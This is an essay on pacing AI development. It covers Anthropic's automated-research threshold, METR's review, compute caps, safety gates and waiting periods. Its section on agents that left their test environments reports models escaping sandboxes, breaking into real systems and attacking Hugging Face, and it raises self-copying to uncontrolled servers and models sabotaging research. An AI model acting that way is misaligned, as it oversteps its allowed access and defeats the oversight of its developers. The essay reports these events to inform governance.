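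METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a scientific field. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The evidence from public use helped make the conclusion convincing in May, but it did not exist in February, and such evidence cannot help a company decide whether to release a model.

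The review was also out of date because neither it nor the risk report covered Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had when METR sent it the final drafts on 27 April. Anthropic assessed that model in its system card, the document of test results that accompanies a new model. According to *Overview*, a summary of the card, capabilities were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the faster trend is taken to begin.

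Most of that range lies above a doubling. Anthropic attributed the faster trend to advances by human researchers, so it concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than ever. The judgement now depended on the cause of the acceleration, which is harder to measure than the acceleration itself.

### August: "less than 2" or 1.97?

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document, on 14 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that it disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) considered that rating noticeably less confident than before, because the company's best task-based tests no longer separated strong models from stronger ones.

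By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two.

METR read a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

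The public version described 1.97 as "less than 2", which is accurate, but a reader could as easily have imagined 1.4. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic was effectively at the threshold and could not tell whether it had crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July, so METR's main complaint was about how Anthropic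 had described a very close judgement.

### Three filings in fifteen days

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it twice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the three versions.

In the original version, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on "what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

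Anthropic's newest released model was Claude Mythos 5.2, and its system card carries the date 9 November. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

### How can both statements be true?

The policy's threshold can be met in two ways, only one of which depends on what a single model can do. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its research staff, and it had judged the previous model, Mythos 5.1, to be much less capable than its human researchers. The threshold can also be met by a doubling in the rate of progress, which Anthropic need only "observe or expect".

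Because the threshold uses the word "expect", a company can meet it before any released model shows a doubling. Suppose a company's models used to gain 12 points a year on a capability index. Its newest model is 21 points above its best model from a year ago, which is 1.75 times the old rate. If results from unfinished models lead the company to expect another 27 points over the next year, that is 2.25 times the old rate. The company has then met the threshold, although nobody outside it could have inferred this from its released models.

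Even without forecasts, a rate of progress depends on how several models compare and how far apart they arrived. Mythos 5.2 might improve only modestly on Mythos 5.1 and still be part of a fast series if it arrived soon after. A model that fell well short of replacing a researcher could also help thousands of people enough to double the company's pace. System cards are a poor place to look for an acceleration because Anthropic writes each one about a single model.

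This difference affects whether Anthropic must get outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires this review when a risk report covers a model that itself crosses the threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. If only expected models cross it, a report on Mythos 5.2 and its predecessors might not trigger the requirement. This may not matter in practice, because Anthropic separately plans outside review of its progress on the safeguards for this threshold.

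### What did the declaration change?

The policy required Anthropic to carry out the safeguards it had planned for this threshold, but not to slow down. Some of that work had begun months earlier. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched its ambitious security projects. It also plans to make its staff better at breaking its products' safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

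The plan also includes logging all critical AI development work, which addresses a problem Anthropic raised with investors. The company wrote that as Claude does more of the work, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes", possibly to the point where no group of people could understand or control them. That would also make it harder to judge how fast the company was moving and why.

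Where outside review is compulsory, the policy's terms are fairly strong. Reviewers see the report with only the redactions needed to meet legal prohibitions or protect Anthropic's legal rights, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret, but may otherwise criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic's independent trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. METR had weaker terms in the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it neither did so nor redacted anything.

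In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications of having met the threshold, and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On 30 November Amodei announced steps to slow Anthropic's own work, including a 14-day wait, which the safety policy did not require, before the company uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

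Before February, Anthropic was required to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, didn't think it made sense to keep such a commitment "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic was therefore trying to bring about the acceleration it was watching for. Its argument about competitors may still be right, since rivals with weaker safeguards could overtake it, but its stake in the result is a good reason not to leave the measurement to the company alone.

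### How late was the declaration?

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, the company took 118 days to declare it. At twice the old rate of progress, that time covers what used to take nearly eight months. If the researchers who lean the other way are right, the crossing came later and the delay was shorter. If only future models will show a doubling, there was no delay. The public evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened.

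Benchmark scores reflect research that is already finished, so a company that waits for them to confirm a doubling makes its safety decisions late. Anthropic sensibly reduced this delay by counting what it expected, which let it declare the threshold met without waiting for the scores to confirm it. It deserves some credit for doing so while its own researchers were still in doubt about the summer.

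The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. Its assessment covered the period up to 29 October, twelve days before the declaration. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try unreleased models or get the chance to.

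Anthropic made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. This is a serious concern, because publishing the methods behind an acceleration could help others accelerate too, which pacing is meant to prevent. The concern applies less clearly to a forecast of how fast scores will rise. Such a forecast would give a rival little help in building anything, although it could be commercially sensitive. A regulator bound to secrecy could examine both the methods and the forecast, and publish only whether the threshold was met.

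### Would a company declare a threshold that cost it more?

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide whether the company has met the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies with such discretion to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore the event, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as if the model had crossed it. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

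Anthropic's conduct fits this prediction only in part. In February it dropped the entry-level test soon after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out that a model could pass, which seems to match the first half of the prediction. But in November it declared the threshold met, although it could probably have defended waiting for more data. Securities law may have encouraged candour, since a company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus.

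The declaration also committed Anthropic only to safeguards it had already planned, and left it free to continue training. If the same finding had required the company to halve its rate of progress, the difference between 1.97 and 2 could have been worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic would have had strong reasons to choose the baseline, index and explanation that kept it below the threshold. For a threshold to limit speed, someone other than the company would have to decide when it has been met, with access to the forecasts as well as the test scores.

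## How could a limit on automated research slow AI progress, and by how much?

Anthropic met its threshold without having to slow down, so pacing needs a way to slow development as well as a threshold. Leicht sorts the possible methods into three kinds. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, such as computing power. Safety gates hold development back at certain points until a company meets a safety standard. Speed limits cap the amount of progress allowed in a given time.

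Leicht thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence. He expects governments to try to slow AI down whether or not anyone has worked out how, and without a prepared method they might shut down a laboratory or two, or ban new models. Forecasters' estimates of the delay range from two or three days to about a year, depending on which lever governments use.

### Capping research compute

The most detailed input limit caps the share of computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable. The company keeps all its chips and can use the remaining computing power for safety work or to serve customers, which still earns it money. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving its products. Leicht notes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to.

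Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, give an example of how a company's computing power might be divided before and after such a change:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer output that goes into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
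| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To enforce a cap, somebody has to know what the chips are doing. Larsen and Dean would therefore begin with what they call verified compute allocation disclosures, which work in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and the datasets.
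2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand. A job that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of its method and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure, and the company reports any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

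The website version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), adds that each disclosure should describe a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that the company did not count as capabilities research, so that readers can judge whether the sorting was fair. Dean and Larsen think that with further auditing measures the error could stay at about 6%. An error of six percentage points would still matter under a low cap, because a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

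Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on research inputs needs verified disclosures of how companies use their computing power, even when the limit is on something else. To confirm that a company is keeping a new model out of its research, for example, an auditor must know what runs on all of the company's chips. Disclosures could also help before any law exists, because a company that slowed down voluntarily could use them to prove it to its rivals.

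Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to negotiate something more durable. The delay is limited partly because the cap applies to research's share of computing power, so the amount used for research can still grow as the total grows. If the company in the table cut that share from 66% to 15%, it would keep 23% of its research compute. If its total computing power then grew by 180% a year, its research compute would return to the original amount in about 17 months, unless the regulator lowered the cap.

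An earlier AI Futures proposal, by Lifland and colleagues, is stricter. Companies would have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. The regulator would not have to decide what counts as safety work, because a company that used its safety computing power to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the newest models. Lifland and colleagues would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

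The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a conditional limit, in which companies would move resources to deployment and safety once AI passed a threshold. The limit would not burden companies before then. But they could not respond until someone declared that the threshold had been met, and Anthropic may have taken 118 days to declare that its own had been.

### Who should give up the computing power?

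Safety research could also get its chips from customers instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources in an economic model of one AI company during takeoff. In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, but can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and cannot delay any capability past a deadline.

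If the chips come from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If they come from capabilities research, the capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. But the company also spends longer at each level of danger, and customers wait longer for better models. Which source sacrifices less value therefore depends on how much customers would gain from the end of takeoff. If they would gain a lot, taking chips from them now sacrifices less than making them wait.

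In Gan's baseline, early safety research paid for by customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous version. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research improves on this by at most one percentage point. This supports spending heavily on safety even if nobody slows down. It is weaker evidence about a long slowdown, because the model limits how far the regulator may delay anything. The model also leaves out benefits of delay unrelated to safety research, such as time for courts and schools to adapt.

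### How deep would a cut have to be?

Suppose a public institution needs 12 months to respond to a change in AI, and AI is progressing at twice its old pace. By the time the institution has responded, AI will have made as much progress as it used to make in 24 months. A regulator would have to halve the pace to bring that down to the progress AI used to make in 12 months.

Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, gives the size of the cut if progress is proportional to research output. The answer depends on what happens to labour:

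- If labour stays the same, the cut affects only experiments. Research compute must then fall until (research compute)^0.45 equals 0.5, and 0.5^(1/0.45) is 0.21. The company would have to manage with about 21% of its present research compute.
- If AI does all the research labour, and runs on the chips that the regulator is restricting, labour shrinks along with the experiments. Halving both halves output, because 0.5^0.55 × 0.5^0.45 = 0.5. The company could keep 50% of its research compute.

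The gap between these cases depends on how much experiments matter, which is uncertain. Greenblatt's range of plausible exponents gives these results:

| Exponent on labour | Research compute left, if labour is unchanged | Research compute left, if AI labour shrinks with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 21% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 50% |

Actual companies in 2026 are between the two columns, since people still do part of the work and a cap does not slow them down. As AI takes over more of the research, companies move towards the right-hand column and the same cap slows them more, which is useful in a limit meant for automated research. This effect depends on how the rules count chips. Larsen and Dean count the computing power that runs AI agents working on capabilities as capabilities compute, so their cap would restrict AI labour as well as experiments.

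The illustration also ignores larger training runs, to which Greenblatt attributes a third of AI progress. If those kept growing at their old rate, research output would have to fall to 40% of its present level to halve the overall pace. Research compute would then have to fall to 13% of its present level if labour stayed the same, or to 40% if labour shrank too. A cap like Larsen and Dean's, which includes training, would also slow the progress that comes from larger training runs, so research would not have to be cut quite as much.

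Tadepalli's case for restricting research compute does not depend on exactly how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from the extra chips. Even if AI's help to researchers was the main cause, the agents that provide that help also need chips.

### Safety gates

A safety gate requires safeguards that match a model's capability once it reaches a specified level. Before a company trains a model further or deploys it, someone tests whether the model has reached that level. If it has, the company must show that its security and safeguards are good enough, and the government can stop further training or deployment until they are.

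Amodei proposes a gate of this kind as the last of five principles for a federal law. It would block training or deployment if models reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The other principles would supply much of what the gate needs. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, the government or licensed organisations would test the model, and outside evaluators would work inside the company. The government could stop internal use as well as public release, so the gate could apply to automated research.

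Nobody can predict how much delay a gate would cause. A company with its safeguards ready might not be delayed at all, while one that could not solve a problem might have to wait indefinitely.

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 works somewhat like a gate. The company postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more are moving, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

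Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the six weeks, so staff can find better methods, improve existing models, and apply what they have learned to the postponed run.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since a six-week delay can use up much of a company's lead over its rivals but barely change when anyone reaches a dangerous capability. If the company uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, they are useful even if they delay nothing.

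### Gates or caps?

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks compute caps are more promising than the gates Amodei wants. The project has also argued that, for now, companies should not use safety cases as the way to pace AI.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had made a strong case for gates, provided somebody could run them well. A fixed cap gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, but time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. A gate can also respond to a particular problem. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, slowing down helps a little, but the company really needs to stop using that model. A gate also rewards companies for choosing safer designs, whereas a cap treats careful and reckless companies alike.

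Their version of a gate was a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. That ceiling is very high, since with three companies at the limit, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months and 66% in three years. A monthly ceiling also allows more total risk the longer the dangerous period lasts.

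The main argument for caps is that a government could enforce them now. Nobody can yet measure existential risk to within a percentage point, and companies would pressure assessors to find their models safe. A hostile government could also use a vague standard to punish a company it disliked. A cap is the same number for every company, and an auditor can check compliance against records.

Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, to address the worry that the government would act arbitrarily. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, because so little is known about how to assess such risks, but still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge themselves.

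On present evidence, caps look like the better tool for controlling speed. They would slow research even if the assessors got the risks wrong, and a gate does nothing to slow a company whose safeguards are good. But caps are a poor substitute for gates in other respects, because a company could obey a 15% cap and still train a model that it could not control or protect from theft.

### Waiting periods and other speed limits

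Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants a principled line somewhere between the help AI already gives with research and a closed loop that runs without people. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could make the period much longer.

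Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety and security teams may use a new model during those 14 days. Häggström criticises Amodei for waiting to adopt the longer period until competitors do.

A more detailed scheme comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong:

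1. While a model is in training, the company saves a copy of it, known as a checkpoint. It sends an outside auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact contents.
2. The waiting period starts. It might be 10 days at first and eventually 90. The company may test the checkpoint for safety and go on training it, but may not use it for other internal work.
3. When the period ends, the company may use that checkpoint.
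4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early. A company might need a corrected model, for example, to stop an older one that is already doing damage.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of them was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. It is broader than Amodei's because it restricts nearly all internal use, not just research on capabilities. It allows training to continue during the wait because a halt would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would build up in the meantime and then produce a sudden jump.

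A waiting period is a short lag, a term used in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). Under a lag, a company may do research only with models that are at least a certain age, or no more capable than the ones it had that long ago. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of nine months. Under a freeze, the law fixes a level of capability, and companies may not use any model above it for AI research.

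Under a lag, the permitted models keep improving, so AI's help with research keeps growing, but later than it otherwise would. Under a freeze, that help can grow only if companies run more copies of the permitted models or use them better. A freeze would therefore stop better models from speeding up research, though companies could still build and sell them.

The advantage of lags and freezes over caps is that they slow research substantially only if AI is making it much faster. Someone who thinks that talk of an intelligence explosion is overblown should therefore expect such a rule to have little effect. Lags and freezes also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage the research it works on. If a lag applies only inside the company, the public may get a new model before the company's own researchers do, which would let outsiders find its faults first.

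Caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, according to elifland and romeo, who would ideally combine a cap with a lag or freeze. The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag or freeze would do more later.

These measures limit an input, AI labour, whereas a true speed limit would apply to progress itself. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. For example, a regulator might let a company's best model gain 12 points a year on a capability index and stop further training once the company had used up that allowance.

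Such a rule would require a good index, but not a prediction of how much a cut in computing power slows progress. Current methods can distinguish a doubled pace from the old one but could not show that a company was 10% over its limit. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down.

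Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence can get, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). These would restrict the level AI reaches rather than how quickly it gets there, though a limit that rises on a schedule would in effect restrict speed too.

### Why does a 60-day wait buy so little?

A simple estimate would be that a 60-day wait delays each generation of models by 60 days. Häggström calculates the delay from Anthropic's 14 days this way. He assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond anyone's control and that nothing happens during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this as a generous estimate, to show that even then the promise would delay AI by less than three months.

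The actual gain is smaller because research continues on the previous model during the wait. Gould and Bostock point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. The company loses only the difference between the two.

Suppose each new model makes research g times as fast as the one before, and the company waits W days before using a new model for research. During the wait, it does only as much research as the new model would have allowed in W/g days. The wait delays research by W × (1 − 1/g) days, as long as a generation takes at least W days. A 60-day wait causes a delay of 10 days if g is 1.2, and about 3 days if g is 1.05.

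Over several generations the delays add up. Suppose the next model would take 90 days without a waiting period, and each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast:

| New model | Arrival without a wait | Arrival with a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 90 | Day 100 | 10 days |
| Second | Day 165 | Day 185 | 20 days |
| Third | Day 228 | Day 258 | 30 days |
| Sixth | Day 359 | Day 416 | 57 days |

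Six models have each waited 60 days, or 360 days in all, but the sixth arrives only 57 days late. In this example, a waiting period barely slows research that is speeding up gradually. It would cause much more delay if each model brought a large jump. With g equal to 2, each 60-day wait would cause a delay of 30 days, and with a very large g, the delay would be nearly 60. So Amodei's comparison with a control rod is fair because the wait would matter most if the loop were about to run away, though it would do little to restore the pace of a few years ago.

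A longer wait would delay AI more, but it would also keep more capable models away from useful work. Exempting safety research would allow some of that work, but someone would then have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, as they would under a compute cap.

### How reliable are the modelled delays?

All the published figures below come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model of takeoff. They measure the delay to different end points, so they are not directly comparable:

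| Limit | Estimate by | Delayed until | Delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Other research continues |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | The wait applies throughout takeoff |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Same |
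| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | AI Futures' latest takeoff model |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days | Same |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Same |
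| 15% cap on research compute | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Starts in January 2027 |

The waits delay later end points more, as expected if the lost time accumulates. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he calls his assumption about the 60- to 90-day wait generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use many smaller improvements immediately.

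Gould and Bostock's results fit well with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both rely on the same project's model. A change to one assumption can matter more than any of the limits. In the variant in ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), AI is slow to learn which experimental results will be useful in the real world, since that is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. With no limits, AI in this variant first outperforms top experts at nearly everything in February 2029. When ronbodkin let this kind of judgement improve as fast as AI Futures assumes, the date moved to June 2027.

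That is a difference of 20 months, compared with about a year for the strongest limit in the table. The models are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. Even if the dates are wrong, it seems safe to say that a 15% cap would delay AI more than a 60-day wait would, and that postponing one training run while research continues would delay it very little.

Whether a delay is long enough depends on how much time was left without it. With a delay of 126 days, the institution that needs 12 months would have just enough time if superintelligence were otherwise eight months away, but would be about two months short if it were six. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's present proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he hoped for in his September essay. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step, and Lifland values it partly as practice, since a company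 that has never kept a new model out of its own research would learn what such a rule involves before it had to follow a stricter one.

### Would slowing down let China catch up?

The most common objection to all these limits is that they would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese companies continued at the same speed, Larsen and Dean's cap would use up that whole lead, and even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would use between a third and two thirds of it.

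Chinese developers might not be able to keep up their pace if American companies slowed down, because they make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and adopting American methods, and there would be fewer new models and methods to learn from. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

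*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States' advantage in computing power, about nine times China's, is more important to protect than a lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. An American company could therefore slow down, let its lead shrink, and still be able to speed up again. Chips taken out of research could run AI for businesses or the military.

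This reply is weaker if China pools its chips in a single project, an objection Parrack considers. If five American companies split nine units of computing power equally and one Chinese project had one unit, each American company would have an advantage of only 1.8 to 1. The reply also depends on export controls on advanced chips continuing to work. Amodei wants those controls tightened. He also argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

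A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal it. Parrack and the AI Futures Project point out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. If a company raced to build a much more capable model and China copied it a week later, the company's lead would last only that week. If the company slowed down and used the time to improve its security, it might end up further ahead. This only works if companies use the time for security, and a compute cap or waiting period would not by itself make them do so.

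The objection is therefore weaker against a delay of a few months than against one of several years. An American limit could probably delay progress by up to about a year before the risk of losing the lead became serious. The many years of slowdown that Lifland wants would probably require an agreement with China.

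## Which near-term dangers would this measure miss?

A limit on automated AI research could work as intended and still leave people exposed to a domain hazard, a danger that comes from one field of ability, such as finding flaws in software or designing pathogens. Its severity depends on what models can do in that field, who can use them and how good the defences are. All three can change in ways that increase the danger while AI research continues at its usual speed.

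AI models can become dangerous even if progress never speeds up. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on an index of hacking ability, and a model 10 points above today's best could shut down a hospital's network without help. At that pace, such a model would arrive in ten months, and a company could build it without breaking a rule against speeding up research.

People who raise this objection can accept that research speed matters. They only need to show that a danger can grow while research speed stays within its limit, and there were several possible examples in 2026.

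### Hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat AI's growing hacking ability as a national security risk.

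Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). On that trend, a model that strong would have appeared around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

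These benchmarks mostly test exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker must also find a flaw, and the evidence for a jump in that ability is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so part of the rise may have come from searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

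*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means ability grows 5.9-fold a year rather than 2.8-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though this could be a one-time jump.

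Automated research does not seem to have caused Claude Mythos's strength. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz attributed it largely to a renewed ability to train bigger models, and thought hacking had become frightening in a way that other abilities had not. Anthropic credited its human researchers for its faster progress. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Epoch AI's general benchmarks still showed no recent speed-up in August. A regulator who relied on those benchmarks, or who counted only the acceleration that AI had caused, would have had no reason to act in April.

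A regulator with access to Anthropic's internal models might have noticed the general acceleration in AI abilities that METR later dated to about October 2025. But METR found this in the autumn of 2026, half a year after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The case supports the objection, but less strongly than if hacking had been the only ability to speed up.

So far, the damage has been smaller than people feared. A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security specialists were calmer than governments. Early users still had to direct such models and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). But access was restricted during that month, so the limited damage is weak evidence of what would happen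 if anyone could use the model. Epoch AI thought that, with wide availability, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments. Some broke into real systems while trying to complete a task (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These incidents required capable models and inadequate barriers, and they could have happened at any speed of research.

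A limit on automated research might have allowed the test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the waiting periods proposed so far let a company test a new model before using it for research. IFP adds that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A government that relied on those laws and on measures of research speed might not have learned of it.

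Automated research could still make such failures worse, because models may improve faster than a company's monitoring. OpenAI could shut its agents down because they were running on its own servers, but IFP worries that models may soon be able to copy themselves to servers that nobody else controls.

### Biology

In April 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 its Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on practical problems in virus laboratories. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. In the same month, Anthropic reported that its own progress was well short of double its old rate. The two companies are different, but the dates show that a model can outscore experts on a dangerous subject before a leading developer reaches its threshold for automated research.

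SecureBio also publishes an index of biology ability that uses the same method as Epoch AI's general one. Leading models have passed the expert baselines, and their scores are still rising.

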